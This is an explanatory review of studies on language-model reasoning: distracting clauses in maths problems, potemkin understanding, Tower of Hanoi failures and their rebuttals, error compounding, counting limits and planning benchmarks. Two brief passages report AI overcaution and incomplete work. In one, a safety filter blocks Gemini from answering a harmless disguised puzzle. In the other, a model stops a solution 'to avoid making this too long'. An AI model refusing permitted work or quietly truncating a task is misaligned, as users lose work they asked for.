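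Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After they accounted for this, the difference in results was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining cases. The size of the numbers also stopped mattering when models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. The model Phi-2, for example, seems to have used the right method but made arithmetic mistakes. Only two models had results for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

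With only 100 original problems, a small drop is hard to detect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. Many models' scores fell together, but larger numbers in the problems would also cause that. The main GSM-Symbolic test is therefore not evidence for or against a general failure of reasoning, and the repeat covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

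Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the most famous part of the original study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

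Every model the team tested did worse when clauses of this kind were added. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 65 per cent, and even o1-preview declined significantly. A pupil might subtract the five as well, since school problems seldom mention a number for no reason. But the researchers also put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the extra clause, so the models could copy the right steps. Most of the models they highlighted still did not recover. A few weaker ones improved a lot, which is hard to explain.

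Later tests with irrelevant information have given conflicting results. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to make a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules mixed in. Adding 32 such rules did not affect most models, and several open models, including Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss 20B, answered every question correctly even with 128. The accuracy of one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65 per cent with 64.

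*DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to Bengali mathematics problems. Reasoning models' accuracy fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, and one standard model's fell from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent. The most harmful details were quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story. This may explain the disagreement, because a model can ignore a rule unconnected to the question more easily than a quantity that the calculation might need, such as five small kiwis.

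*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model on problems with irrelevant remarks added, such as a 46 per cent probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model gave far more attention (the weight a network puts on earlier text) to the irrelevant words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The distraction may have caused the errors, or the model may have spread its attention more widely because it was already failing to solve the problem. These newer studies mostly used small open models. They show that training for reasoning does not by itself prevent distraction, but not how the leading systems of late 2026 would perform.

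### Does the model read the instruction?

A model can also do a task correctly without using the instruction. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022). They gave models an instruction and a few examples in which one sentence did or did not follow from another. The models often learned the task as quickly with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones.

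In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, published the same year, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell across twelve models, including GPT-3. The examples seem to have indicated the kind of text and the possible answers, with the rest coming from the models' training.

Webson and colleagues found in 2023 that people, like the models, ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well. But people followed misleading instructions, and the models did not. Misleading instructions are therefore the better test of whether models treat instructions as people do.

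The most recent dispute is about Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments and described in Nature in 2025. Centaur predicts participants' choices across 160 experiments, including tasks and people absent from its training. Binz and colleagues suggested that a single model might capture many aspects of human thought.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the method with which Oskar Pfungst exposed Clever Hans, and took away the information that understanding would need. The two researchers, at Zhejiang University, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

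- They removed the instructions and kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They removed everything except the list of choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J, whatever came before or after.

Liu and Ding compared the probability that Centaur gave to people's actual choices with the probability from specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions, and even when it was told to output J. It beat them on two tasks when it was given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand its instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

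The instruction to output J is a weaker test of understanding than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the record still contained that participant's earlier ones. If the participant had been pressing I half the time, a reader who understood everything would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction, and so would not predict J.

The bare list of choices avoids this problem, because it contains no task to understand. Centaur's success there shows that, on two of its best tasks, a model can beat the specialists without being told what the experiment is about. That is a serious problem for a model of human thought, but it doesn't show that Centaur ignores the text. On every task, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions. Liu and Ding acknowledge this, and suggest that the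 original wording may simply have resembled the training data.

This result applies less well to ordinary chatbots. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar transcripts rewards a model for finding patterns in people's choices, whereas developers train chatbots to follow new instructions.

### Correct definitions, wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argued that asking a model to define a concept, as a teacher might ask a pupil, is a poor test of whether it understands the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

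They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake.

An interpretation of a concept labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and one interpretation is correct. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches the correct one on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it matches the correct interpretation on every keystone question but not everywhere else. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, passing a human exam doesn't guarantee that they understand the subject.

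To measure this, the researchers used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use each concept they had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The potemkin rate is the share of these follow-up questions that a model got wrong.

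For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" doubles the share of wrong answers so that a rate of 1 means pure guessing. For example, a model that defines a sonnet correctly and then misjudges 11 poems out of 40 is wrong 27.5 per cent of the time, and its potemkin rate is 0.55. The average rate for classification was also 0.55, so models misapplied the concepts about 27.5 per cent of the time, not more than half. For producing and editing examples, where the share is not doubled, the average was 0.40.

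An error rate of 28 or 40 per cent is still high for someone who has just given the right definition, but the study's weak point is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, and did not report how often people make errors on the same questions. Some questions also involve judgment. For the psychology concepts, experts labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable readers may disagree about which bias, if any, a post shows.

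The choice of keystone is also open to doubt, since pupils too learn definitions by heart. In response, the researchers counted a concept as known only if the model both defined it and used it correctly several times. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. This is a reasonable answer, but ten questions are a demanding test, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about a third of the time.

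Another test measured whether models agree with themselves, by having each model produce an example of a concept and then judge in a separate query whether that example was valid. On the doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, not much better than guessing, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfectly consistent, but it did no better than the others at editing examples, with a rate of 0.52. It may have had consistent misconceptions or disagreed with the graders. In either case, the claim that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept fits GPT-4o much better than it fits DeepSeek-R1.

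A second, automated procedure found more errors. Models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered the new questions and then graded the answers, including some they had deliberately made slightly wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report an average rate of 0.62, which they again doubled, so the grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. They call 0.62 a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes, but it can't be a minimum share of wrong answers because it is doubled.

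### People depend on familiar content too

People who know a rule can't always use it, although the potemkin argument assumes they can. In a 2013 study, Gary Lupyan found that people who could say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still thought 798 was "less even" than 400.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move the painting. Both people and models did better on such problems when the object was a distant city such as Chicago than when it was a painting, although the answer is the same.

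People got 71 per cent of the problems right overall. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers matched theirs most closely, got 61 per cent. GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent, but their answers matched people's less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

The errors were not just lapses of attention. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, and some defended their wrong answers.

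The most extreme result came from a question about whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. Of the people asked, 79 per cent correctly said colder, but fewer than 1 per cent did when the question used stew instead of coffee.

The answer that almost everyone gave to the stew problem may not be wrong. People usually assume that a speaker mentions a stove for a reason, so they may have concluded that Ali was heating the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. But the coffee problem can be read the same way, and most people didn't read it that way. The same defense also applies to the models that subtracted the small kiwis, since they too treated an irrelevant detail as if it mattered.

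The researchers then looked for the source of the errors in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed only irrelevant content, such as "painting" to "mountain". They ran the original problem, replaced one head's output with its output from a changed version, and measured how much the model's answer changed. This showed which heads responded to the relation and which to the content.

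When they then switched off Gemma's most content-sensitive attention heads, its answers soon stopped resembling people's. Switching off the heads that tracked relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models, and switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more.

People's scores varied with the content of the problems, so the heads that carry content were always likely to account for the resemblance. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that the models were using content to solve the problems and were not merely distracted by it. Nobody can run this experiment on people, so the claim that people and models share a mechanism rests on the similarity of their errors. The models also had heads that tracked relations. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internals of the best-performing models, which may work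 differently.

A drop in score after a change of wording doesn't by itself show that a model is only matching patterns, because people's scores drop too. The useful measure is how much further the model's score drops than a person's. The studies that report the best-known drops don't make this comparison. Studdiford and Lupyan did, using problems that weren't perfectly suited to either people or models, and the best models did better than people.

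It also matters whether the error can be corrected. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that the person who puts the painting to the south can reconsider and see the mistake. GPT-4 recovered most of its lost accuracy in base nine after sixteen worked examples, but eight solved problems did little for most of the models that had trouble with the kiwi problem. GPT-4's errors in base nine therefore seem like those of a person who is out of practice, while the kiwi errors are much closer to the brittleness that critics have long described. The fact that people also make mistakes would do little to reassure anyone who relied on such a model to count.

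## Why do models fail when an easy problem gets longer?

Researchers can also make a puzzle longer without changing its rules or wording. In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that reasoning models which solved short puzzles failed completely on longer versions. Some critics took this as proof that the models don't reason. Most of the argument since then has been about whether the models lacked the right method or had it but made mistakes carrying it out.

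### Four puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which N disks of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, stacked by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never putting it on a smaller one.

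In the Tower of Hanoi with N disks, the player has to move the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg before moving the largest to the last peg, then move the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. No single move is hard. The player moves the smallest disk on every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

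In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles with and without written reasoning, and compared a DeepSeek reasoning model with a related ordinary one. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

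As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning, but near the size at which they failed, their reasoning got shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave the full solution method and they only had to carry it out.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out within days and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its main objection is that the models ran out of room for their answers or cut them short. In one replication, a model's output contained part of a solution, followed by a statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

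At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens hold about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The models failed well before that limit. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models misjudge how much they can write. The Apple team dropped all sizes above 12 disks from a revised version. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. If a model had only cut its answer short, the moves it wrote would have been correct.

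Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection that output limits cause the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position with each request. It still had trouble at around eight disks. Output limits therefore can't be the main reason for the wrong moves, though early stopping may still explain why the reasoning got shorter.

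Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat for three people cannot get six or more pairs across, and the Apple team had scored models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. The revised version leaves them out, with the explanation that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. But the models the Apple team tested mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings, so the impossible puzzles don't explain those failures.

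When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That takes almost 200 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings are safe. The hard part of River Crossing seems to be finding a solution, and the solution's length seems to matter much less.

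Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Many programming courses include this program, so the models may have remembered it. But they had the same memory available when they wrote out the moves, so they probably didn't fail there because they lacked a method.

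The Apple team answered that a program doesn't count, just as a student can't answer an integration exam with the output of mathematical software, because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. That is a reasonable thing to test, but a model that fails may still know the method.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n moves right in a row is pⁿ. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so 99.9 per cent accuracy per move gives about a 36 per cent chance of a perfect run (0.999^1023). With 99.99 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 90 per cent. The table shows the chance of a perfect run, in per cent, for several sizes.

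| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01 | 2 | 66 |

A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but hardly any eight-disk ones, although it is no worse at any single move. We should therefore expect a model that knows the method but occasionally makes a mistake to start failing suddenly as the puzzles get longer.

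A constant error rate explains only part of what the Apple team found. If Claude made mistakes on 1 per cent of moves, the first would come at around move 100 on average, which roughly matches the result for ten disks. But with eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40, which implies an error rate of about 2.5 per cent. At that rate Claude would have finished fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but it finished nearly all of them. With 12 disks it went wrong before move 50. So the error rate varied with the size of the puzzle and was lowest on the small ones.

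Models may fail on longer problems because they become less accurate at each step as the task goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this decline even when models were given the plan and the knowledge for a long task. The models made more mistakes when the preceding text already contained mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but written reasoning reduced it.

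The Apple team also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. Sampling sometimes picks a wrong token to which the model gave a low probability, but at a setting called temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks at temperature zero. It did slightly better with random sampling, solving 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles. Unlucky draws are therefore not the main cause. This doesn't rule out slips, because the most probable token can also be wrong at scattered points in a long answer.

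In River Crossing, however, models fail too often for small slips to be the explanation. A model that made a mistake on one crossing in ten would still complete 11 crossings about a third of the time, but most of the models almost never did. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of this puzzle, which would make it another case of models doing worse on unfamiliar material.

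### What has changed since

Errors compound, so small improvements in accuracy per move have large effects, and results from 2025 go out of date quickly. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no figures to support this.

Retests of slightly older models have given mixed results. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size without help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and still found sudden drops in performance, often of more than 50 per cent, once a puzzle passed a certain size.

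Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that understands the algorithm should get worse gradually as problems get longer, and that a sudden drop suggests it relies on shallow rules of thumb. But the formula they give for compounding error produces a sudden drop even if the model applies the right algorithm throughout. Their results show that these models still failed on longer problems, but not why.

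Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model. The closest test is Lee's room-swapping game, in which three recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each got all five games of 1,000 swaps right. A model that made more than about one mistake per 1,600 swaps would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 5,000 without an error. The result supports Bubeck's view because the game, though different from the Tower of Hanoi, is also long and easy, and a single mistake can spoil the answer.

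Planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that newer models can follow more steps than the ones Apple tested, though unevenly. He doubts that they have learned the algorithms and thinks they more likely draw on a growing stock of examples. Either could raise scores on the same puzzles, so a higher score can't show which explanation is right.

### Slips and consistent mistakes

The models may have gained nothing from having the solution method in the prompt because they already knew it and made mistakes carrying it out. Someone who knows long division can still get a long calculation wrong, and being taught the rule again does little to help. Their mistakes will be in different places on each attempt, so repeating the calculation will usually reveal them. Someone who has learned the wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, so they need to be taught the right one.

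People also make mistakes when an easy problem gets longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people get the Tower of Hanoi wrong with eight disks, but he replied that we invented computers for exactly this kind of work. This is a fair complaint about a product, but it doesn't show whether the models know the method.

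In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (May 2026), Panda, Kadasi and colleagues gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of simple calculations to carry out, with no puzzle to solve. For example, a model might start with 4 and 2, add them to get 6, subtract 2 to get 4, divide by 2 to get 2, multiply by the earlier 6 to get 12, and subtract the earlier 4 to get 8. On average, the models gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with 5 steps and 20 per cent with 95. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when steps used results from up to seven steps back instead of just the previous one.

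Many of the failures occurred because the models skipped steps or gave no final answer, not because they made arithmetic errors. Among models that showed their work, the share of steps completed correctly before the first mistake fell from 89 to 28 per cent.

The individual steps were also harder in the longest problems. Some of these problems used only multiplication, and multiplying by 50 more than 90 times gives a number with over 150 digits. The averages also include two small models that got almost everything wrong at every length, so we can't calculate an error rate per step from those averages. But Panda and colleagues show that a model can be given every instruction and still not carry them all out.

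If the errors are slips, repeating each step and taking a vote should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the software sent a fresh query containing only the current position. It repeated the query until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other, and discarded badly formatted answers, which tended to contain other errors too. The system made every move correctly, using fairly small models without reasoning training.

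If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves. That gives the model a 99 per cent chance of solving the puzzle with 20 disks. Voting helps only if p is above one half. If the model gets a move right 40 per cent of the time, the same vote gets it right only about 16 per cent of the time.

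Some steps in a long problem are much harder for a model than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and measured the error rate at every step. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini never had an error rate above 8 per cent at any step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it got most steps right nearly every time, but with 12 or more checkers on each side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2, run with little reasoning, had the same problem with 15 checkers a side. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side and 96 per cent of those with 16, but none with 15.

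The models usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly, so these consistent mistakes don't come from misunderstanding the game. For example, o4-mini left one checker out of a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi have numbers, so a missing disk is easier to notice. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers as well, but did not test this. They did get GPT-5.2 to solve every 15-checker puzzle by having it predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions.

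### Counting identical items

Models miscount long rows of identical items, even though counting them involves no puzzle. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Between the oldest and newest models, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a model can take in grew about 80-fold.

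In the median case, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent when the row grew by a tenth of the model's capacity. That drop is too sharp to come from compounding slips. If a model had a fixed chance of losing count at each item, the row would have to get about seven times longer for accuracy to fall that far. The wrong answers also followed patterns, with many being round numbers and some being off by exactly 100.

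In 77 models that can run with written reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity from turning it on was zero, although individual models gained or lost a lot. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Reasoning helps with the room-swapping game because each line of notes says who is where, and the next swap names the people it affects. In a row of identical letters, a model can write "40 so far", but nothing in the row shows which letter was the fortieth, so it can't tell where to continue. A person would put a pencil mark there, but a model can't mark its input. Copying the row out with numbers attached would require keeping one's place in the same way, and the two models that Dai and Fan asked simply to copy a row began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. (A model that can run a short program avoids the whole problem.)

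In a task where objects change places, turning on reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. In a counting task, the factor was 1.07.

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six models with public parameters. They trained a simple formula to estimate it from the network's internal numbers. The formula worked at every layer they examined and was most accurate in the early ones. Once the row exceeded a model's capacity, the estimate from the early layers still rose as the row got longer, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. So the network still carried some information about the count that did not reach its answer.

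Reading a number out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so Dai and Fan took the internal states for the last 8 to 12 items of one row and put them into the processing of another, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses these states to count, it should carry on from the first row's total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. This is good evidence that those states hold the count, at least in some models.

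Dai and Fan use "task modeling", a term in their paper's title, to mean keeping a running summary that every step changes and that no single word in the text records. This is much narrower than the ordinary sense of modeling a task, which includes understanding the goal and what remains to be done. Counting commas involves no purpose that a model could misunderstand, and an agent can name and write down most of what it needs to remember, such as which files it has already edited.

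Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long work. Their main reason for thinking it might matter is that counting capacity correlates with the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by the research group METR. The correlation remained after they allowed for general ability, and it also held after they corrected for having searched 66 benchmarks to find it, but it covers only 24 models. When they added counting capacity to a general index of ability, the improvement in predicting METR's results was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

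## Can language models plan?

Planning is usually hard because a move that achieves one part of the goal can get in the way of another. The Tower of Hanoi is easier, because someone who knows the method can write out the moves without looking ahead. Between 2022 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group collected the best-known evidence that language models couldn't plan. In 2026, a language model solved more problems of the kind used in planning competitions than the programs that had won the most recent competition.

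### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of some objects, the facts that are true at the start, the available actions and a goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) defines an action in the standard way, by its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write planning problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language).

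The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The hand can't reach the goal by going straight for either half. If it puts B on C immediately, A is stuck at the bottom of the tower. If it clears A and puts A on B, it can't then move B onto C. It has to move C from A to the table, then put B on C and A on B.

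| Step | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The last column gives the same plan in Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the problem. In ordinary Blocksworld, the hand can pick up a block if the block is clear, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three facts are false. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same action is called attacking an object, and it requires "province", "planet" and "harmony". Afterwards "pain" is true of the object and the other three are false. A solver who doesn't recognize the original problem has to work out from such rules that attacking B is a useful step towards overcoming B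 from C.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action is allowed when s contains all its preconditions, and the new set of facts is

s′ = (s − facts made false) ∪ facts made true

A validator is a program that applies this update for each action in order, then checks whether the goal is true. If someone left out step 2 above, the validator would reject the plan at step 3, because the hand would still be holding C. It needs no answer key, so it accepts any plan that works, however long, and the names make no difference. Checking a plan takes one update per action, but someone looking for a plan faces a number of possible arrangements that grows very fast as blocks are added. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million.

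### GPT-4 and the disguised blocks

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with the Mystery names and none with random strings as names. Adding a worked example that listed what was true before and after each action raised the Mystery score only to 54. They also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 solved theirs.

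Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". Drew McDermott had introduced similar disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked from the rules alone.

GPT-4's collapse is strong evidence that it relied on the names, but the study has no human comparison for it, since the 50 people saw only the ordinary version. The Mystery names also do more than remove information. They suggest a story about violence, which a solver has to ignore. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a later study from the same group, reproduces a case in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answer to a Mystery problem because a safety filter had stopped it. (The random strings avoid this difficulty, and GPT-4 did no better with them.)

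GPT-4 often failed to predict the result of a plan even when it didn't have to choose the moves itself. In another PlanBench test, it was given a sequence of allowed actions and had to work out which facts would be true at the end. It got 191 of 600 right.

Valmeekam and colleagues thought that everyday use had led people to overestimate how well models plan. A wedding plan, for example, requires broad knowledge of weddings, which models have, but its steps seldom undo one another and its readers tolerate mistakes.

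In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati's group proposed that a language model suggest plans and that reliable external software check them and send back the errors. The group had already tried this on problems that GPT-4 had failed. With up to 15 rounds of error messages from a validator, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35 of 50 delivery problems, but only 5 of 50 Mystery problems.

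The group doubted that a model could check plans itself, because they had found models no better at verifying plans than at writing them. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from telling the model exactly how to check. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to go through its own plan action by action, test each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state. Its score on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent without outside feedback. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing on Blocksworld from the same method.

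Reasoning models write out this kind of checking without special instructions. QwQ-32B, for example, does well on both ordinary and disguised Blocksworld. But *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that its successful solutions to disguised problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

### Against the competition winners

The PlanBench problems have at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions take at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; updated in 2026 with newer models) uses 360 newly generated problems that are much harder, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks. In other domains, the solver has to run a lift, paint floor tiles or make sandwiches for children with allergies.

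Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. A standard validator called VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

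| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu with ordinary names and three fewer with random ones. Each model had only one attempt, so gaps this small might change in a second run. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 39 with random ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. But chance can't explain the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose tested versions date from April and August 2025. Corrêa and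 colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably caused it.

The models also produced long plans. One of GPT-5's plans for the lift had 1,729 steps, all of them valid. The Tower of Hanoi solutions that models failed to produce in Apple's study were far shorter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied widely between domains. It did best where a plan repeats similar actions many times, solving 44 of the sandwich problems while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. It did much worse at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld, it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method always works and requires hardly any search, so a good score in Blocksworld is limited evidence that a model can weigh alternative plans.

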